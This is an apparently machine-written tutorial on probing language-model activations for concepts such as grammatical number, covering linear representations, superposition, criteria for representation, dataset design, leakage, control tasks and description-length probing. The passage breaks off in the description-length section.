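# How to map what a language model represents for a concept, and how that representation expands with training and scale

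## What it means for a language model to represent a concept

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns each entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network's parameters (hundreds of billions in large models) until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing, without anyone programming in the rules of grammar. The trained network continues "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is", so something inside it must differ depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for such internal differences and tries to establish how the network uses them. Developers of some open models have released them in several sizes, with copies saved at many points in training, so researchers can study how representations form and grow.

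Grammatical number is a convenient concept to start with because English has only two values for it, singular and plural, and people rarely disagree about the labels. The verb form a model predicts also shows directly whether the model treated the noun as singular or plural.

### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) examines the internals of one of the smallest, Pythia-70M, which has six layers and about 70 million parameters. The model first splits its input into tokens from a fixed list of 50,304. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces that don't always make sense. *What do Large Language Models Represent?* (Ruyant) gives the example of "undesired", which some models split into "und", "es" and "ired". A common plural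 like "keys" is usually a single token, with no separate token for the ending, so the model has to learn from usage that "keys" is related to "key" as "dogs" is to "dog".

For each token, the model looks up a vector, which has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts. One of them, attention, is the only part that moves information from one token to another. It computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It then takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It converts these scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the value vectors. Finally, it multiplies that sum by another matrix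 and adds the result to the token's residual stream.

The other part, the feed-forward block or MLP, treats each token separately. One matrix expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit, and a second matrix shrinks the list back to the original length. The hidden units are the model's neurons. After each layer, then:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

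An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final token's residual stream with a vector for each vocabulary entry. A larger dot product makes that entry more probable.

After "The keys on the table", a model predicts the verb from the residual stream of "table", but the verb must agree with "keys". Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore expected an attention head to match the last token with the subject and copy a plural marker from the subject's stream to the last token's. The head's output matrix would turn this marker into something closer to "produce a plural verb", which would match the vocabulary vectors of "are", "have" and "do". Their interventions were consistent with this. When they removed the plural features from plural subject nouns, Pythia-70M produced singular verbs, and the reverse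 change produced plural ones. The corresponding singular features had a weaker effect, which suggests that the model represents the singular largely as the absence of a plural marker. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results.

### Concepts as directions

Early work looked for concepts such as the plural in single neurons, or in single entries among those 512 numbers. It mostly found polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neurons, attention heads and layers are all poor units for dividing a network into parts.

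The usual alternative is a direction: a vector in the space of activations, which may draw on many entries at once. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes concepts this way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

where h(x) is the activation for input x, each w is a fixed direction, and each ρ(x) gives the degree to which the input has some property. If one of the properties is "plural", then going from "key" to "keys" adds roughly the same vector as going from "dog" to "dogs". A dot product with a suitable vector reads the property off, and adding or subtracting the direction ought to change it. Some concepts need more than one direction, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) accordingly words the hypothesis in terms of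 linear subspaces, the flat regions that a set of directions spans.

The evidence is unusually good for grammatical number. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searched for directions along which activations vary widely and strongly affect the preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". A single axis was enough in six models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Removing it degraded agreement, and flipping it inverted grammatical number throughout freely generated text. This result covers only one concept with two values, so it does not show that every concept is represented this simply. It is also not obvious why a deep nonlinear network would represent any concept this way. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes the success of linear methods as surprising and largely unexplained, and seeks an explanation in the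 transformer's architecture.

### More features than dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a unit of representation, usually a direction, that responds to one describable property of the input. A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Superposition means encoding more features than there are dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Shi and colleagues' formal definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a stated error.

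Their smallest planar example puts three features into two dimensions. Take three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap of two such arrows is their dot product, which is −0.5 for each pair. Perpendicular arrows would have a dot product of 0. We store a set of active features by adding their arrows. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow and replace any negative result with zero.

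| Active features | Stored point | Raw readings for A, B, C | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Recovery is perfect when one feature is active, but when two are active, both come back at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features. The scheme is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time.

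Superposition, in which feature directions overlap, is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several features. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and the features don't interfere with each other. In the noun example, if the plural direction overlaps with the directions of other features, a reading along it picks up some of their activity, and deleting it does them some damage.

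### Three tests for calling a state a representation

Machine-learning papers tend to call any internal vector a representation. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects that the word, used this way, no longer refers to anything of theoretical interest. Philosophers of cognitive science generally set stricter requirements. Harding (2023) gives the most workable version of these in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding splits the model in two at some activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token, and applies three criteria to that activation.

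The activation must carry *information* about the property. Harding measures this as mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), which is the uncertainty about the property Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. If half the nouns in a sample are plural, H(Z) is one bit, and an activation that fully determines whether a noun is plural carries the whole bit. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from activations. A low enough error guarantees that the information is present. Carrying information is a weak requirement. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age though no system reads them.

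The rest of the model must *use* that information for the task. Harding's test is to intervene on the activation, reducing its information about number while leaving everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse. Leaving everything else unchanged is hard. In "The man with the children", an edit meant to erase number might also scramble the encoding of which noun is the subject, and the verb would then be wrong for that reason instead.

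A state that represents a concept must also be able to *misrepresent* it. Suppose a model incorrectly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If we decode the subject as plural from the activation, and moving the activation towards singular restores "is", then the activation misrepresented the subject's number. The error would not be a misrepresentation if the activation carried no information about number.

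Yetman accepts the first two ideas but rejects the third as a condition. He takes four conditions to be jointly sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Shea, the philosopher whose account Harding draws on, ties correct representation to success and misrepresentation to failure. Yetman replies that a traveller who reads the compass rose backwards on a map of Toronto will reliably get lost, even though the map is accurate and guides everyone else. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a somewhat similar case in a real model. On trials where the model had picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 73.9 percent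 of the time. An error in the output is therefore poor evidence of an error in the state. But Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle, and the criterion is useful when the aim is to diagnose a particular mistake.

Harding holds that a state represents a property relative to one task, while Yetman wants the attribution to hold across tasks, since a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city. Neither view is wrong, but an experiment on verb agreement shows only that a state represents a property for that task.

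Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, holds that relations between states, like single states, must be used by the network to count as representations. Distances between activations may mirror some structure in the world, but they represent it only if some operation in the network uses them. Attention is such an operation, since it computes dot products between vectors.

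Ruyant asks instead what the model as a whole represents for the people who use it. He argues that norms of appropriate use determine this, just as they make a map of Lisbon represent Lisbon even when someone lost in Brussels uses it. He concludes that language models represent appropriate text rather than the world. Grammatical number is a property of text, so the noun example does not depend on whether he is right.

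### Information without use

BERT, an older transformer that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, has a state that passes the information test but fails the test of use. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a noun was singular or plural at all 12 layers. They then erased number from the noun's activation, one layer at a time, by repeatedly finding the direction a probe relied on and projecting it out, until no linear probe could recover the number. The erasure harmed verb agreement up to layer 8 but made no difference after that. By then the model had copied the number to the verb's position, where erasing it harms agreement only after layer 9. In the last layers, the noun's activation still encodes its number, but the agreement mechanism no longer uses it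 there, though some other task might.

Models other than BERT show the same pattern. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that only some of the features active on plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three variables from models that process strings of brackets: nesting depth, distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack. Removing the subspaces for depth and distance barely changed performance, but masking attention to the top-of-stack bracket ruined it. The comparison is a little weaker because the two interventions differ in kind. The reverse can also happen. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that influenced the answer although a linear probe could barely read the count from them.

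### Four things "the representation expands" can mean

The claim that a model's representation of a concept grows with training or size is ambiguous in a way that matters for measurement.

The expansion of a representation may mean that the concept becomes easier to decode. For example, a probe of fixed type, trained on a fixed amount of data, predicts grammatical number more accurately from a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) than from an earlier one. This is the easiest change to measure, but the probe is soon right nearly every time, and its accuracy then cannot be used to detect further change.

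Expansion may mean that the concept splits into finer distinctions. Among the features in Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found one that seems specific to human plurals such as "children", and another that the model uses only when other words stand between subject and verb. To measure this kind of expansion, one counts the sub-features and checks that they respond to different inputs or have different effects. The check is necessary because sparse autoencoders, the networks that Solinsky and Pakhomov used to extract features, can split one feature of the model into several of their own.

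Expansion has a third, geometric meaning, in which the concept takes up more dimensions or its values come to lie on a more complex shape than a line. Schiffman shows that the number of dimensions can grow without any new computation. Small transformers that had learned to add numbers modulo 53 continued to train under weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and the subspace for the task grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions sufficient to do the task stayed the same, because the networks had spread one computation over many redundant copies. Mallory raises the further possibility that a medium gains dimensions to which no operation is sensitive. Measuring this kind of expansion therefore requires counting both the dimensions the representation occupies and the dimensions the task requires.

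Last, the concept may gain reach, meaning that the model represents it for more kinds of input and uses it for more purposes. For example, a model may come to represent grammatical number on rare nouns as well as common ones, in long sentences as well as short ones, and for pronouns as well as verbs. To test reach, researchers can fit a direction on one kind of input, then check whether it also reads the concept on another kind and whether intervening along it works there. This test is worth running even when a probe succeeds on every kind of input, because the probe may be reading several narrow encodings rather than one broad one. Lasri and colleagues found this in BERT, which encodes number on nouns and on verbs along separate directions. Erasing the noun directions at the verb's position had almost no effect.

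A representation can grow in one of these senses without growing in the others. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight checkpoints each, using probes for task answers rather than grammatical number. By training step 1,000, a probe could read the answers almost perfectly at every model size. But adding the probe's direction to the activations had no effect distinguishable from that of random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The activations' component along that direction grew by as much as 57 times, with no matching gain in influence over the output. The test was narrow, since it used a single intervention at a single layer, and a direction that is good for reading may not be the one that later layers depend on. Schiffman's axis, chosen partly for its effect on the output, did steer finished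 models. Still, the probe's score alone would have made these representations look complete at step 1,000, when more than 99 percent of training remained.

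## Defining the concept and choosing the examples

A probe learns whatever separates the examples with one label from those with another. If the plural sentences in a dataset are longer than the singular ones, the probe may learn to detect length instead of number and score just as well. Several decisions made before any measurement therefore determine what a result can mean.

### From a concept to labels

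An operational definition is a rule for labelling every example without looking inside the model. For grammatical number, we can call a noun plural if it takes a plural verb in standard American English. By this rule "scissors" is plural although it names one object, and "news" is singular although it ends in -s. "Committee" is singular in American English but often plural in British English, and "deer" can be either, so its label depends on the context. A rule based on meaning or spelling would label some of these words differently, and it is easier to leave those words out than to argue about how to label them.

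Other concepts need other kinds of label. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a collection of 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages, covers agreement in number, person and gender. Person requires three classes. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) used numerical labels, which were the integers from 1 to 40 in one experiment and the latitude and longitude of 45 cities in another.

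Choosing a label format means assuming something about the concept's structure. Numbering the days of the week from 1 to 7 puts Sunday six steps from Monday, so a regression on those numbers could do badly even if the model encodes the week perfectly as a circle. Treating the days as seven unordered classes avoids this problem but gives no information about their order. A third option is to assign each day an angle, 51.4 degrees after the previous day's, and predict the angle's sine and cosine.

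When concepts form a hierarchy, each example needs a label at every level, and each higher category needs a balanced mix of its subcategories. For example, "children" is a plural noun that refers to humans. If most plurals in the data refer to humans, a probe for "plural" may partly detect groups of people. This could happen in Pythia-70M, which has a feature that seems specific to human plurals.

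### Minimal pairs

The two sentences in a minimal pair differ in a single respect. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), contains 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the ungrammatical "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A script generated the sentences by filling in linguists' templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Both sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. Twenty people judged samples from every set, and their majority judgment matched the intended one for 96.4 percent of pairs.

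Six of the sets concern subject-verb agreement. Some contain an attractor, a noun of the opposite number between the subject and verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake". GPT-2 scored 22 points lower with an attractor than without one.

These pairs don't suit a number probe without changes, because they contrast grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. "Casseroles" is plural in both sentences above, and a model that processes text from left to right computes identical activations for it in both, since the sentences differ only after that word.

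The pairs do test a model's behaviour. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reduced each pair to a shared opening with one right and one wrong continuation, each a single token. For example, "The octopi" is followed by "have" or "has". Four agreement sets yielded 3,577 such items. The paper left out the versions with no shared opening, in which the subject changes and the verb stays the same.

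For probing, the subject must change and the text must stay grammatical up to the reading position. Solinsky and Pakhomov used pairs with the same number of tokens, such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog ...". They warn against relying on a single pair of verbs. "Is" and "are" also introduce the progressive ("is running"), and "has" and "have" the perfect, so a feature that affects one of these pairs may have to do with tense or aspect. They ended up with 367 verb pairs and 1,700 noun pairs.

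*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had conceded the implausibility but pointed out that it affects both members of a pair equally, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. That is a good answer for comparisons within a pair but a weaker one for a probe, which may learn a direction that works only in sentences like BLiMP's.

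Minimal pairs also make the task unusually easy. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes to detect demographic attributes. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). It was about 1.0 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text, where many sentences contain no such marker. Much of this drop is arithmetic. If a share α of the sentences carries the marker, even a perfect probe must guess whenever both of the sentences it compares lack one. The best possible AUC is then

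1 − (1 − α)²/2

which is 0.755 for α = 0.3. A noun dataset full of "deer" and "sheep" without context would have the same problem.

### Properties that vary along with number

| Property | How it can stand in for number | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity | Some words, like "people", are nearly always plural | Use every noun in both forms |
| Spelling | Most plurals end in -s | Add plurals like "men" and singulars like "bus" |
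| Length | Some plurals split into more tokens than their singulars | Keep nouns with two single-token forms |
| Frequency | The singular is usually the commoner form | Include nouns like "parent", which are commoner in the plural |
| Topic | Some subjects attract more plurals | Put both forms into the same sentence |
| Template | "These" comes only before plurals | Use "the", and every template for both forms |

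Token length needs checking because two forms of the same word can differ in length. In Pythia's vocabulary, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". Solinsky and Pakhomov kept only words whose two forms were both single lower-case tokens with a leading space. They also dropped words like "houses", which can be a noun or a verb.

A form's frequency matters both in the probe's dataset and in the model's training data. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025), a study of phrases like "day to day", used at most 20 sentences per noun to keep common nouns from dominating the probe. This cap does not control for how often each form appeared during the model's training. Accounting for that requires counts from a large corpus.

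If the singular and plural sentences come from different sources, they may also differ in typography or formatting. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a probe on captions reached an AUC of 0.996, which fell to 0.730 after both classes were presented the same way. The paper recommends treating near-perfect scores as a warning and listing the features that best separate the classes, even after balancing. In one of its datasets, a moderator bot's standard message remained after balancing for length.

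### Where to read the activation

For a property of a word, the obvious place to record the activation is the word's last token. In a left-to-right model, later words cannot change that activation, so "The keys on the table" and "The keys in the car" give the same activation at "keys". More examples of the same word therefore add data only if the text before it differs.

For models of this kind, researchers commonly start with the last token of the text, from which the model predicts the verb. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) follows this practice. If both sentences of a pair end in "table", any difference between the word's two activations must have come through attention, so a successful probe shows that the model moved information about the subject to that token. However, the last noun is itself singular or plural, so "table" and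 "tables" must each follow singular and plural subjects equally often.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages activations over all tokens, which suits properties that are spread over a passage. For the grammatical number of a single noun, averaging dilutes the signal with activations from unrelated words.

The choice of layer is harder to settle in advance. Bayazit and colleagues used the middle layer because earlier work had found abstract linguistic information there, while the first and last layers deal more with the input and the next prediction, respectively. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also found that middle layers generally did best. But in BERT, information about grammatical number moves from the noun to the verb partway through the network, so the best layer depends on the token. It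 is safer to record every layer and plot the results across all of them.

Software can also distort results. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found that a widely used library applies the model's final normalisation only to the last layer's activations. Their average length dropped from 393 to 273, putting them on a different scale from the other layers' activations. In another of Yen's models, the code inserted the start-of-text token twice. A probe on that model scored at chance, and removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the score. Printing the tokens of a few examples is enough to catch the duplicate.

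### Keeping words and templates apart

A probe needs new examples for its test, but a new sentence with an old word may not be new enough. Imagine a model that has a separate direction for every word form and nothing that plurals have in common:

key = (1, 0, 0, 0), keys = (0, 1, 0, 0), dog = (0, 0, 1, 0), dogs = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Suppose a model represents "key", "keys", "dog" and "dogs" on four separate dimensions and has no representation of number. If we collect ten sentences for each form and split the 40 at random, all four forms will almost certainly be in the training set. A linear probe can then learn the weights (−1, 1, −1, 1), where a positive score means plural, and classify every test sentence correctly by memorising the forms. With activations of 512 numbers, it can memorise several hundred word forms this way. If we instead train on "key" and "keys" and test on "dog" and "dogs",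 the weights are (−1, 1, 0, 0), so both test words score 0 and the probe can only guess. If the plurals did share a direction, "dogs" would score higher than "dog".

*HyperLex* (2016) calls this problem "lexical memorisation". The remedy is to split the data by lemma, the dictionary form of a word. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), which studies relations between words, if "body" is in the training set, neither "body" nor "bodies" can be in the test set. Pairs with one word in each set have to be discarded, which leaves less data. *HyperLex* also reports results for random splits, on the grounds that a system in ordinary use has usually seen the words before. The lemma split is the relevant one for testing whether a model represents grammatical number in general.

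Leakage can also lower a score. Yen's data contained pairs of near-identical texts with opposite labels, and a random split often put one text in the training set and its partner in the test set. A probe that relies on similarity then gives the partner the wrong label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, and rose to 0.56 when each pair was kept on the same side of the split. "Key" and "keys" are an example of near-identical texts with opposite labels.

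Templates need the same separation, or the probe may learn one rule per template. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recommends using each group's name to compute which split it belongs to, because a random shuffle changes the split without notice whenever the dataset grows. It also found that removing confounds did not remove leakage, so confounds and leakage need separate checks.

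### How selection creates findings

Suppose we test 1,000 neurons on 100 nouns, half of them plural, and predict "plural" whenever a neuron is active. Suppose also that the neurons are unrelated to whether a noun is plural, and each is active on a random half of the nouns. Each neuron gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. About 44 of them will get 59 or more right, which counts as significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the best will get about 66. The probability that a neuron picked in advance scores that high by luck is 0.0009, but among 1,000 neurons we should expect about one to do so. On 100 new nouns, the best neuron will get only about 50 right.

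The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and a neuron needs 70 correct answers to pass. The correction is stricter than necessary when neurons behave alike, because there are then effectively fewer than 1,000 independent tests. Choosing the neuron on one set of nouns and scoring it on another removes the need for the correction.

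*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual analysis, uncorrected for multiple tests, found regions that appeared to respond. The paper produces a similar result with a BERT model that has random weights. Some components of the model's activations correlate "significantly" with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Trained models can also produce misleading results. In one that Wu and colleagues examined, the selectivity of the best neurons fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 on new data.

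Choosing the best layer using the test data inflates scores by an amount that varies between studies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that reporting the best of 12 layers this way added only 0.001 to 0.019 to accuracy. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, the same practice added 0.034 on average and 0.191 at worst. In 9 of 36 cases, it was the only reason an intermediate layer appeared better than the output. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so 12 layers give far fewer than 12 independent chances of a high score by luck. The size of the effect presumably also depends on how noisy the test scores are.

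The number of candidate layers also affects comparisons between model sizes. *Character Information in Language Models* probes 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, because probing every fourth layer had given deeper models more chances at a high score.

Sometimes the bias works against the claim and so doesn't undermine it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) argues that probes transfer poorly between subject areas. It picked the best layer for each new area, which could only make transfer look better than it was.

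### The running example in full

| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Labels | Singular or plural, by the verb the subject takes in American English; half of each |
| Nouns | 1,000 of the 1,700 with two single-token forms in Pythia's vocabulary, without doubtful cases like "deer" or any noun used in the templates |
| Training | 600 nouns in "Today the key near the table", "She says that the key behind the door" and "We know that the key beside the car" |
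| Development | 200 other nouns in "Perhaps the key by the window" |
| Test | The remaining 200 nouns in "As usual the key under the tree" and, scored separately, "Often the key that the woman saw" |
| Second noun | Singular and plural ("table", "tables") equally often with each form of the subject |
| Reading positions | The subject noun's token and the last token |
| Layers | All layers of the residual stream; any choice among layers, neurons or settings uses the development nouns |
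| Behaviour | The logarithm of P(singular verb)/P(plural verb), averaged over the 367 verb pairs, with likelier verbs counting for more; the 3,577 BLiMP items as an outside check |
| Controls | Random labels; the same network with untrained weights; separate scores for irregular plurals and for nouns commoner in the plural |

The training set combines 600 nouns in two forms each with two forms of the second noun and three templates. This gives 7,200 activations at the last token but only 3,600 distinct ones at the subject, because the second noun comes after it. The test sentences contain only 200 independent nouns, so error estimates should treat the noun as the unit.

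The days of the week need a different split because there are only seven, and a classifier cannot predict a class missing from its training data. We therefore train on all seven days, using the same sentence templates for each ("The meeting on Monday"), and test on new templates. If we label the days with angles, we can also leave out one day at a time. A regression trained without Wednesday should place it between Tuesday and Thursday if the model encodes the week as a circle.

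## Training a probe and judging its result

A linear probe gives each activation h a score, w · h + b, where w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single number. Training a probe means choosing w and b. The three common ways to choose them can give w quite different directions from the same data.

### Three linear probes

The difference of class means needs no optimisation. Average the training activations of the plural nouns to get μ₊, average those of the singular nouns to get μ₋, and set

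w = μ₊ − μ₋ and b = −w · (μ₊ + μ₋)/2

This choice of b puts the boundary halfway between the two means, so a positive score means plural.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

P(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ log P(correct label of hᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training examples, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. No formula gives the best weights directly, so software improves them in small steps. The usual procedure is to rescale each activation entry to the same spread, fit the probe for several values of λ, keep the value that works best on the development nouns, and score the test nouns once. With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* derives a concept subspace from such a probe by subtracting the average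 weight vector from each class's vector and keeping the directions that remain. For C classes there are at most C − 1 of these directions, so the seven days of the week yield at most six.

Ridge regression predicts a number y instead of a class. It minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

and has an exact solution. If X holds one activation per row, with the average activation subtracted, then w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. For the days of the week, we would fit one ridge regression to the sine of each day's angle and another to the cosine, then recover the angle from the two predictions. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in y that the predictions account for on held-out data.

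### The difference of means by hand

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, x and y. Across three nouns, the singular activations average (2, 2) and the plural ones average (2, 4). The difference is w = (0, 2) and the midpoint is (2, 3), so b = −6 and the score is 2y − 6.

| Noun | Activation | Difference of means: 2y − 6 | Weights (−1, 1): y − x − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | (0, 0) | −6 | −1 |
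| dog | (2, 2) | −2 | −1 |
| bird | (4, 4) | +2 (wrong) | −1 |
| keys | (0, 2) | −2 (wrong) | +1 |
| dogs | (2, 4) | +2 | +1 |
| birds | (4, 6) | +6 | +1 |

The probe gets two of the six wrong, even though it has found exactly what the model adds to make a noun plural, which is (0, 2) in every case. It makes these errors because the nouns also differ along the diagonal, and that variation affects the score. Logistic regression with a small penalty finds weights close to (−1, 1), which cancel the variation along the diagonal and separate the classes perfectly.

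Hai and Li prove a general version of this. If the activations in each class are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, no classifier of any kind has a higher AUC than the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, omits the factor Σ⁻¹, so it achieves the same AUC only if multiplying by Σ⁻¹ leaves its direction unchanged, as when activations within each class vary equally in all directions.

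The difference of means is the natural choice for estimating how an activation changes with the concept, for example to plan an intervention. It also works with few examples, since it doesn't require estimating how hundreds of activation entries vary together. Given enough data, logistic regression is usually better for predicting an example's class from its activation. Ridge regression is the obvious option for numerical labels.

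The choice matters in real models too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the direction of a trained linear classifier with the difference of means for several moral concepts, using 32 training pairs per concept and activations of 2,048 numbers. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged between 0.67 and 0.72, compared with 0.71 in the noun example. Another popular method takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. With this little data, it produced weak classifiers whose directions had cosines of at most 0.26 with the trained ones.

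### Control tasks and the trouble with strong probes

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with its own hidden units, can be used as a probe to find distinctions that no straight boundary captures. But its success is harder to interpret. If an activation preserves the word's identity, a flexible probe with enough data can learn any labelling of the words by itself. A high score would then reflect what the probe learned more than what the model learned.

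Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this capacity with a control task. They assign each word type a random label, which stays the same in every context, and train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels. In the noun example, "key" and "keys" might both get "plural". The labels of different words are unrelated, so the probe has to memorise each one separately. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. A probe that scores 0.97 on the real task and 0.71 on the control task has a selectivity of 0.26.

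Hewitt and Liang found similar figures for ELMo, an older recurrent language model, when probes labeled each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on random labels. It often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", while the linear probe more often gave the intended tag, singular proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected plurality and proper-noun status separately and combined them itself. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but using fewer hidden units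 did.

Strong probes can still be useful. In finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, an MLP scored 92.3 percent and the simplest probe 89.0, so the simpler probe probably could not extract some of that information. It is sensible to start with a linear probe and accept a nonlinear one only if it scores clearly higher on the real task without a matching gain on the control.

A probe's accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose words also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest. In the noun experiment, no test noun occurs in training, so every probe would score about 0.5 on the control task. Selectivity would then not measure memorisation, which the split already rules out. To measure selectivity, we should train and test the probes for both tasks on the same nouns and hold out a template instead.

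Selectivity also depends on the number of activation dimensions. With 1,200 noun forms in the training set, a linear probe on 512 dimensions almost certainly cannot fit random labels for all of them, but a probe on 4,096 dimensions can. Selectivity may therefore be lower in a wider model even if both models encode grammatical number in the same way.

High selectivity shows that a probe has not simply memorised words, but the probe may still rely on spelling. A probe that detects the ending -s would be highly selective, because the rule carries over from one noun to another and is useless for random labels. The irregular plurals are needed to rule that out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

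There are also objections to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it by returning the label each word had in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's power and how easily the probe can identify words from the activations.

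This complicates comparisons between layers, but it can also explain them. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer had an accuracy of 97.2 percent and a selectivity of 26.0, compared with 96.6 percent and 31.4 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe used it to predict the part of speech. It seems best to report accuracy on both the real task and the control task, not just the difference between them.

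### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe does after training, but not how much training it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both in one number by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. If Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, the measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels.

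The online version of the method works as follows:

1. Put the examples in random order and divide them into blocks of increasing size.
2. Send the first block without a probe, at a cost of log₂K bits per label for K classes.
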